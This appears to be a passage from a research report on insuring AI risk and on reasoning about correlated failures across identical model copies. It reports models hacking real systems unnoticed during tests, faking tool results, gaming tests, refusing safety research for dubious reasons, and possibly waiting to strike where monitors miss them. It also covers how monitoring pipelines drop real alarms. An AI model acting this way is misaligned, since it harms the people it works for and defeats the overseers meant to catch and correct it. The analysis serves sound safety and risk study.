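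Trout and colleagues also think that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, are too relaxed about AI risk. In one survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate. In another survey, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, and a business that doesn't use autonomous agents can manage its AI risk adequately without a way of governing them, so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

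Some insurers are now excluding AI. *The coverage gap*, an AI Central newsletter article, reports that Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording that most American commercial insurers use, issued forms in January that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick notes that insurers often narrow coverage less visibly, by changing definitions or application questions, so a customer may not notice until it makes a claim. But insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, without adding exclusions, according to an August Reuters report cited in Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026).

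Insurers' main worry is that many customers could make claims at the same time. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. If 2,000 customers each claimed $1 million, the total would be $2 billion.

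The market for models is concentrated enough to make this plausible. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three providers account for over 80% of business deployments, so at least one of them must supply more than a quarter. Suppose a fault in one provider's model hits all of that provider's customers and no one else. For this kind of loss, an insurer whose customers mirror the market is then no better diversified than if it had fewer than five independent customers, even if it has sold a million policies. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort AI losses into those that insurers openly cover, those they silently cover, those they exclude, and those that fall outside private insurance. They consider dependence on a few models the clearest example of a new problem that AI poses for insurers.

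In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a study of this risk. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that failures could spread across whole industries because AI systems that seem independent can have the same underlying weaknesses. The researchers distinguish concentration, where many firms depend on one provider or data center, from correlation, where separate systems fail in the same way because they were built on similar data or make decisions in similar ways. A firm can detect concentration by asking its suppliers what they use, but correlation may show up only later, as a pattern in claims or lawsuits.

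The study sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The first zone holds limited losses with clear causes, which ordinary insurance can in principle cover. The second holds risks that have identifiable causes but could hit many companies at once. The third holds errors where it is hard to establish how the system reached its decision or who is liable. The fourth holds systemic risks whose size and causes are almost impossible to determine beforehand. According to Cueto, the study treats rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable.

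The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, a Swiss news report, adds that the university did the work on Zurich's behalf. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the researchers did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Their example of a shared failure, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million computers in 2024, did not involve AI. The study therefore records what experienced insurers worry about but does not estimate ρ.

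An academic paper reaches a similar conclusion by comparing four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, though its author, Martin Eling, also works at St. Gallen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes his view that errors with clear causes and limited losses look insurable, while simultaneous failures at many organizations look much less so. Reported incidents grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns against using these numbers as estimates of loss, because they also reflect wider use of AI and more thorough reporting. Like the fraud examiners' case counts, the incident counts lack a denominator.

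Several of the people who give these warnings sell products meant to address the risk. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes AIUC as a firm that certifies and insures AI agents. Araullo's *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (2026) covers a similar report produced with Armilla AI, which sells AI policies backed by larger insurers. Some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign for new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC's co-authors include researchers from universities, established insurers and AI companies, but co-authorship didn't require them to agree with every claim. The 90% figure is best read as an interested party's estimate, though the arithmetic of shared models doesn't depend on who presents it.

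Even an insurer that wanted to sell AI cover widely would not get a random sample of customers. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, more than 90% of businesses wanted cover for AI risks, and interest tended to be highest among those that used generative AI heavily or had already had serious incidents. A premium based on the average business's risk would therefore be too low for those that bought the policy.

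### The case for treating incidents as ordinary losses

Despite these difficulties, there is a good argument for handling much AI misbehavior as insurers handle car accidents. Most recorded incidents are minor, and a company needs only the average to estimate what they will cost. Suppose its agents run a million sessions a month, one in 1,000 ends in misbehavior, and each incident costs $50 in refunds and staff time. The company should budget $50,000 a month, whether or not the copies fail together.

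The correlation matters less here too, because incidents are common enough for the company to learn the rate quickly. Before launch, its estimate of the rate may be off by half in either direction, so the bill could be anywhere from $25,000 to $75,000. After a month it has seen about 1,000 incidents, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6% if they are independent. It can then use that estimate to set next month's budget.

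Trout and colleagues argue that this approach will always lag behind AI, because the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months and last year's claims come from last year's agents. This is a serious objection for an insurer that sees only claims, once a year, but a weaker one for a company that sees its own records every day. After switching to a new model, the company in the example would have about 230 incidents in the first week, enough to estimate the new rate to within about 13%. Insurers could get closer to this if customers gave them usage data, which Trout and colleagues recommend.

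They also propose that insurers use test results in place of missing claims data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes a related method for converting an agent's observed behavior and its customers' exposure into the loss figures needed for a contract. Both approaches depend on the tests resembling the agent's work. An insurer could charge a higher premium to cover the typical error in OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary chats, but no reasonable premium would cover the worst error, a forecast that was too low by a factor of 21.

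Another argument for the actuarial view is that the people whom agents replace may misbehave more often than their employers think. If only a third of human misconduct is detected, a firm that compares an agent's complete log with an employee's personnel file will overstate the agent's relative risk threefold. A manager who rejects an agent because it misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks should also ask how often the current staff misbehave, though employers have usually not measured this.

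### Where averages stop working

The argument fails for losses that a company can't survive or that are too rare to measure. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance each year that an AI agent causes a $100 million loss. The average loss is $1 million per firm per year. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all 1,000 firms will pay ten claims a year, give or take three, and can charge each firm somewhat more than $1 million.

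Now suppose that all the firms use the same model and the loss comes from one hidden fault in it. The average loss is still $1 million per firm. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it owes $100 billion, which is 100 years of premiums. The insurer would have no way to check its price, because it could go decades without a claim whether the yearly chance was 1%, 0.1% or zero. It might conclude from those years that it had been charging too much, and cut the premium.

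Trout and colleagues judge that private insurers could bear catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. For larger losses, they see a role for governments, perhaps with a fund that AI developers contribute to. They cite the period after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when insurers abruptly withdrew terrorism cover, which halted major construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. They also describe a hypothetical AI disaster that does about $100 billion of direct damage and costs the US economy several trillion dollars as insurers and investors retreat. This scenario comes from a company with an interest in the subject, and they don't estimate how likely it is. Zurich's study also suggests that very large losses may need joint schemes with the state, like those for natural catastrophes and terrorism.

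In the meantime, insurers are limiting their exposure to common causes. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude, at least for now, losses that arise when an upstream model provider fails. If insurers follow that advice, a firm that buys AI cover will be insured against small, scattered losses, which it could have paid itself, but not against simultaneous ones. The firm can reduce the simultaneous losses only through its own arrangements, such as limiting what each agent can reach or how many run at once. Zurich recommends that firms also test whether they can keep critical work going without the system. The firm with 10,000 instances would need to find out who would do the day's 10,000 tasks if the manager had to withdraw the model that morning.

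## What one case, or none, shows about the other copies

After an incident, the manager's decision whether to withdraw the model depends on how much one copy's behavior reveals about the other 9,999. All the copies have the same disposition, so evidence about one is evidence about the rest. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of fault and on how many good episodes came before the bad one.

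### One bad episode and 500 clean ones

The model described earlier has a 1% chance of a hidden disposition to misbehave in 1% of its episodes. Suppose that without that disposition it misbehaves in only one episode in a million, and that the manager watches one instance misbehave in its first episode.

Before the incident, the odds that the model is faulty are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. Misbehavior is 10,000 times as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by 10,000. They become 10,000 to 99, or about 101 to 1, which is a probability of 99%.

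If the instance instead completes 500 episodes without misbehaving, the probability that the model is faulty falls to about 0.007%, or odds of about 1 to 15,000. A faulty model would do this only 0.66% of the time, while a sound one almost always would.

Now suppose the workers are 10,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of having the same disposition. The table shows the chance that at least one other worker has it, after the manager has watched only one.

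| What the manager saw | Another employee | Another instance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 1% |
| Misbehavior in the first episode | 1% | 99% |
| 500 clean episodes | 1% | 0.007% |

Real colleagues are not fully independent, but even the 37% increase found among financial advisers would turn 1% into only about 1.4%.

The 99% figure depends on how likely the manager thought the fault was before the incident. If the manager had put it at one in 10,000, the same incident would raise the probability to 50%. The figure depends just as much on how often a sound model does the same thing. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in about 0.2% of turns. If that were the ordinary rate, one more false result would raise the probability that the model has a fault producing them in 1% of turns only from 1% to just under 5%. Breaking into a stranger's computer is much stronger evidence of a fault,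 because a sound model should almost never do it.

The number of clean episodes before the incident matters too. If the instance had completed about 460 clean episodes before misbehaving, the odds of a fault would be even. If only one incident occurs in a full day of 10,000 episodes, the manager can practically rule out the 1% fault, which would have produced about 100. But a sound model would have only a 1% chance of producing an incident that day, so the manager should then consider explanations beyond the original two, such as a fault that shows only in certain situations. People who learn of an incident from the news can't do this calculation because they rarely know how many clean episodes there were.

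### A fault that needs a trigger

Suppose instead that a faulty model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain trigger, which occurs in one input in 100,000, and otherwise acts like a sound model. The manager again starts with a 1% probability of a fault. After 500 clean episodes the probability is 0.995%, because even a faulty model would almost certainly not have met the trigger. Lowering it to 0.01% would take about 460,000 clean episodes, compared with about 460 for the fault that affects 1% of episodes.

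An incident is also weaker evidence here, because even a faulty model rarely misbehaves. One incident raises the probability of a fault from 1% to only 10%. The manager can learn more by running the same input again. If the instance misbehaves a second time, a random lapse is no longer plausible, since a sound model would have only a one-in-a-million chance of repeating it. A clean second run is less conclusive, for the reasons given earlier.

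A clean record is also evidence only about the kind of work that produced it. Five hundred episodes of sorting mail without misbehavior give a copy no chance to misuse a server password, so they support no conclusion about copies that have one, even though the weights are the same.

### How little failure-free operation proves

Engineers met this problem with software that controls dangerous machines. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that safety requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their study of what testing can establish. In that study, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further *s*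 hours without failing is then

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. An observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or 114,000 years on one machine, to give it even odds of lasting another billion.

Copies gather experience much faster. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform work 720,000 agent-hours a day, so they would reach a billion in less than four years. But few models stay in use that long, and a successor has different weights. A model that the company replaced after three months would have worked about 65 million agent-hours. If all of those hours were clean, the formula gives a 50% chance that the next 65 million would be clean too, and a 9% chance that the next 650 million would be. So a company that expands a deployment tenfold after a clean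 trial can't count on it staying clean.

The formula leaves out other good reasons to trust a program. Littlewood and Strigini considered several, including the quality of the engineering and the structure of the system. They concluded that combining such evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not nearly enough for the strictest requirements. The same limit applies to a developer who wants to show that a model will cause no catastrophe in a billion agent-hours. A developer who is confident of that after a few million agent-hours without a catastrophe must be getting most of that confidence from something other than the clean record.

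### One warning for every copy

Sameness also has a large benefit. Suppose 100 dishonest employees each steal once, and the firm catches 5% of thefts. It will catch about five people and miss the rest. If 100 copies of a faulty model each misbehave once, and the firm has the same 5% chance of catching each incident, it has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one, which is enough to put the manager on guard against all the copies. Monitoring that would be nearly useless against separate offenders may therefore be adequate against a disposition that all the copies share.

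Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relies on this effect. It argues that "just a handful" of clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead the company to remove a model from key work, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely. A misaligned model would therefore have to avoid detection nearly every time, across all its copies.

At the time, Anthropic used a monitoring model to examine at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude produced for more than 90% of the staff. In a test on 187 simulated attacks, the monitor recognized 91%. If each attempt had a 10% chance of being examined and a 91% chance of being recognized, 30 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of raising at least one flag. A real flag could still be missed, because the monitor raised about 10,000 a week, other models filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts in full.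 Anthropic had not tested the whole process from end to end. When it tested a later version, according to thezvi, the filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms.

Staff also have to act on warnings. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only when OpenAI's incident prompted it to search its old records. Misbehavior by one company's model served as a warning about another company's models, which is possible because developers use similar tests and training methods.

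### One repair, and whether it worked

A developer can also improve every copy at once by correcting the model's weights, whereas an employer who retrains a careless worker improves only that worker. IT Brief New Zealand describes how OpenAI turned incidents from actual use into new tests, and changed its training after finding that models forgot instructions in long sessions. OpenAI reported that this improved the model's behavior in extended tasks.

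But a fix that misses the cause fails in every copy too, and the rarer the misbehavior, the longer that failure can go unnoticed. Suppose the manager is 80% sure that a fix has removed the cause of misbehavior, and that otherwise the old rate continues. The firm then runs 70,000 episodes in a week with no misbehavior. If the old rate was one in 10,000, a week like that would happen less than one time in 1,000 with a useless fix, so the manager can be nearly certain that the fix worked. If the old rate was one in 100,000, about half of all weeks would have had no misbehavior anyway, and the chance that the fix did nothing falls only from 20% to 11%.

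The kind of repair affects how much of the old evidence still counts. A filter that blocks a known trigger leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's record remains relevant, but the filter may miss other inputs that cause the same behavior. Retraining may correct the broader tendency, but it produces new weights, so clean episodes from before the change may no longer apply.

### When one case stops everything

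If one incident is evidence about every copy, the safe response may be to stop them all. After the July attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in its research clusters for work in which they could run code or use certain tools. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), these tools could reach the internet. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research.

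The first pause covered only work with tools that could cause damage outside, so chat services did not have to stop. Limiting a pause to one kind of situation makes sense because misbehavior depends on circumstances. But when the manager doesn't know which situations are dangerous, it is hard to make the pause narrow enough to save money and broad enough to be safe.

OpenAI also set a rule for future alarms, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the whole training run or evaluation. A pause within an hour would have come early enough to matter in July, when the agents' message board took a few hours to attract its first 50 members. The rule will sometimes stop a run needlessly.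 If one alert in 100 is real and staff fail to clear 5% of the false ones in time, they will pause about five sound runs for each one with a real problem.

For the firm with 10,000 instances, the choice depends on the expected harm of waiting. Suppose each incident costs $1 million and stopping all the work costs $200,000 a day. If an instance misbehaves in its first episode and the possible fault affects 1% of episodes, the manager should expect about 99 incidents a day and stop at once. If the possible fault occurs only with the rare trigger, carrying on has an expected cost of only about $20,000 a day, so it makes more sense to keep working while investigating. The manager may not know at first which kind of fault it is, and a short pause to replay the bad input is a cheap way to find out.

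### How Anthropic rates the risk

In its risk reports, Anthropic has tried to combine tests, past experience and safeguards into one overall rating of the risk that a model's own misaligned actions will contribute to a catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. These ratings don't estimate how often the models misbehave in smaller ways.

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
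| October 2025 (pilot) | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) carried out the pilot in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic published with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

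In February, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of misalignment. A model with a *coherent* misaligned goal pursues it across many situations and hides it. A model with *context-dependent* misalignment takes on a harmful goal only in a narrow set of situations. These kinds resemble the two faults in the manager's calculation, one that appears in 1% of episodes and one that needs a rare trigger.

Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent goal. Its training methods were unlikely to produce one. Its alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios and pilot use, had found no sign of one. And the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding one from such an assessment. Anthropic was less sure about context-dependent misalignment, because detecting it depends more on which scenarios the testers happen to try. It therefore assumed that rare, undiscovered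 forms might exist.

Next, Anthropic considered eight ways in which a model could do great damage, and asked how often it would have to misbehave and how difficult the actions would be. A model would need to misbehave very often to slow safety research by quietly doing poor work. Tests should reveal such a habit, so Anthropic took the absence of any sign of it as strong reassurance. A model could ruin a few crucial experiments by misbehaving only rarely, but it would need great skill. Tests are less reassuring there, so Anthropic relied more on monitoring and on the limits of the model's abilities. It rated each of these considerations weak, moderate or strong, and used judgment to reach the overall rating.

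In April, Anthropic based its argument on two questions, whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also much more capable, better at getting around restrictions and more independent in its work. It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring and security. Greater ability can raise the overall risk even if misbehavior becomes rarer. If attempts become half as common but three times as likely to succeed, the number of successful attempts will rise by 50%.

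In August, Anthropic defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm it should expect from misalignment with its safeguards in place. As thezvi explains, it divided the main part of this into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment across many situations, and from unknown misalignment in particular ones. Each is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic did not have numbers for most of these factors, and thezvi objects that a formula is of limited use if nobody can measure its inputs.

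Anthropic judged that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but it raised the rating to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Uncertainty and new evidence are hard to separate here, though The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty alone. The incidents were evidence that models could break into real systems during tests without their developers noticing, which weakens any argument that relies on developers noticing.

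The higher rating also follows from another part of the assessment. Anthropic rated the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model as low, and thezvi points out that the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. thezvi leans toward "medium" overall and notes that the labels have no strict definitions, so the change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

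### The argument from continuity

Anthropic has extended the inference from one copy to the others across generations of models. In February, it used this as one of its reasons for thinking Opus 4.6 was probably sound. Many people had used its earlier models, sometimes in high-stakes work, and Anthropic argued that a coherent misaligned goal in any of them would probably have produced warning signs. Since none had appeared, it reasoned, its training methods seemed to produce sound models. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so it was probably sound too.

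Anthropic supported this by reporting that it had seen no major, safety-relevant difference between how its past models behaved in tests and how they behaved after release. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote programs designed to pass a particular test without solving the problem, and this behavior had generally shown up before release. The nearest exception was that Opus 4.5 tended to refuse some safety research for dubious reasons, which AISI found and Anthropic's own tests had missed.

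The record covers few models, however many episodes it contains. Anthropic's February report lists 19. Even if all 19 were sound, that would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with training that produces a faulty model about 15% of the time.

Anthropic said that nobody could use the argument to declare all future models safe, because it holds only when the previous model had similar training and nearly the same abilities, and showed no warning signs to people who were looking for them. Tampering with the training data could also change a model's behavior without changing its abilities. In April, Anthropic gave the argument less weight because the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the steps before it. By August, such steps were also harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as admitting that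 it was less confident about Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in ability.

The argument also depends on how likely the developer was to notice trouble. If Anthropic would have noticed a fault in a past model 90% of the time, seeing no sign of one reduces a 1% suspicion to 0.1%. If it would have noticed only half the time, the suspicion falls to 0.5%. thezvi raises this doubt because Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins when they happened.

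### Attempts that wait for an opportunity

Redwood Research finds the argument from continuity fairly reasonable for misalignment that spreads between instances during use, if past deployments are representative of the next one. But it objects that a growing ability to plan, hack and avoid notice is what would make such spread possible. A developer who watches those abilities grow, and each time cites the lack of earlier failures, would be relying on a record from models that couldn't have spread misalignment this way.

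Redwood Research also argues that attempts at misbehavior may cluster where they can succeed. A misaligned instance with no good opportunity might not try, so a developer might see no failed attempts before a successful one. Suppose an older model never comes across a weakness it could exploit, while its more skillful successor finds one in every million episodes. A billion episodes without misbehavior from the older model show nothing about what the new one will do with that opportunity, because the older model never had it. A company running a million episodes a day would find out after about a day.

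Redwood Research notes that an instance whose goal concerns only its current task can't wait for a better moment, so it might take more risks and get caught. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had goals of this kind, and they wrote down their reasoning in plain language as they worked. Anthropic adds that a model that waits must judge how closely people are watching it and almost never slip in any copy. It thinks models no more capable than those of early 2026 are very unlikely to become able to do this without intermediate failures that people could see.

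These replies hold better for current models than for more capable ones. thezvi expects a fairly sudden change once models can judge which strategies would work, because a capable model avoids attempts that would fail. A developer who shares that worry can't rely on old records and has to give the new model realistic chances to misbehave in a controlled setting, though the model may recognize the setting as a test.

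Developers can also release a model in stages. Anthropic first used Model 2 in a limited way inside the company, where controls were better. If the firm with 10,000 daily episodes gave a new model only 100 of them, a fault that affects 1% of episodes would show up within a week 99.9% of the time. A fault triggered by one input in 100,000 would show up less than 1% of the time, so the firm would probably deploy the model fully without having seen it.

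### Many copies in one situation

Anderson finds Anthropic's August assessments of present risk broadly reasonable, but he criticizes Anthropic for underrating widespread correlated failures. This criticism affects how Anthropic decides what a test can rule out. In February, Anthropic reasoned that a model that misbehaves often, in independent contexts, would need a consistent harmful goal, which tests would probably have revealed. But thousands of instances can share one context. If they all read the same codebase and something in it provokes misbehavior, the harm could be frequent even though the model behaves well everywhere else.

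In the earlier example, a trigger that turns up in one input in 100,000 reaches one of the firm's episodes every ten days on average. If someone puts the same trigger in a file that every instance opens, it reaches all 10,000 daily episodes. The weights and test results are the same in both cases. A developer who wants to rule out frequent misbehavior therefore has to examine what the instances share, as well as how the model behaves on separate inputs. Anderson accepts that such failures are less dangerous than copies that deliberately coordinate against their developer.

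The failure could extend to the monitors. Anderson recommends that monitors always run a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. Anthropic usually uses other versions of Claude as monitors, and trusts them partly because they behaved well in earlier use. So if continuity between Claude models turned out to be a poor guide to how they behave, Anthropic would have less reason to trust either the agents or the monitors meant to catch their misbehavior.
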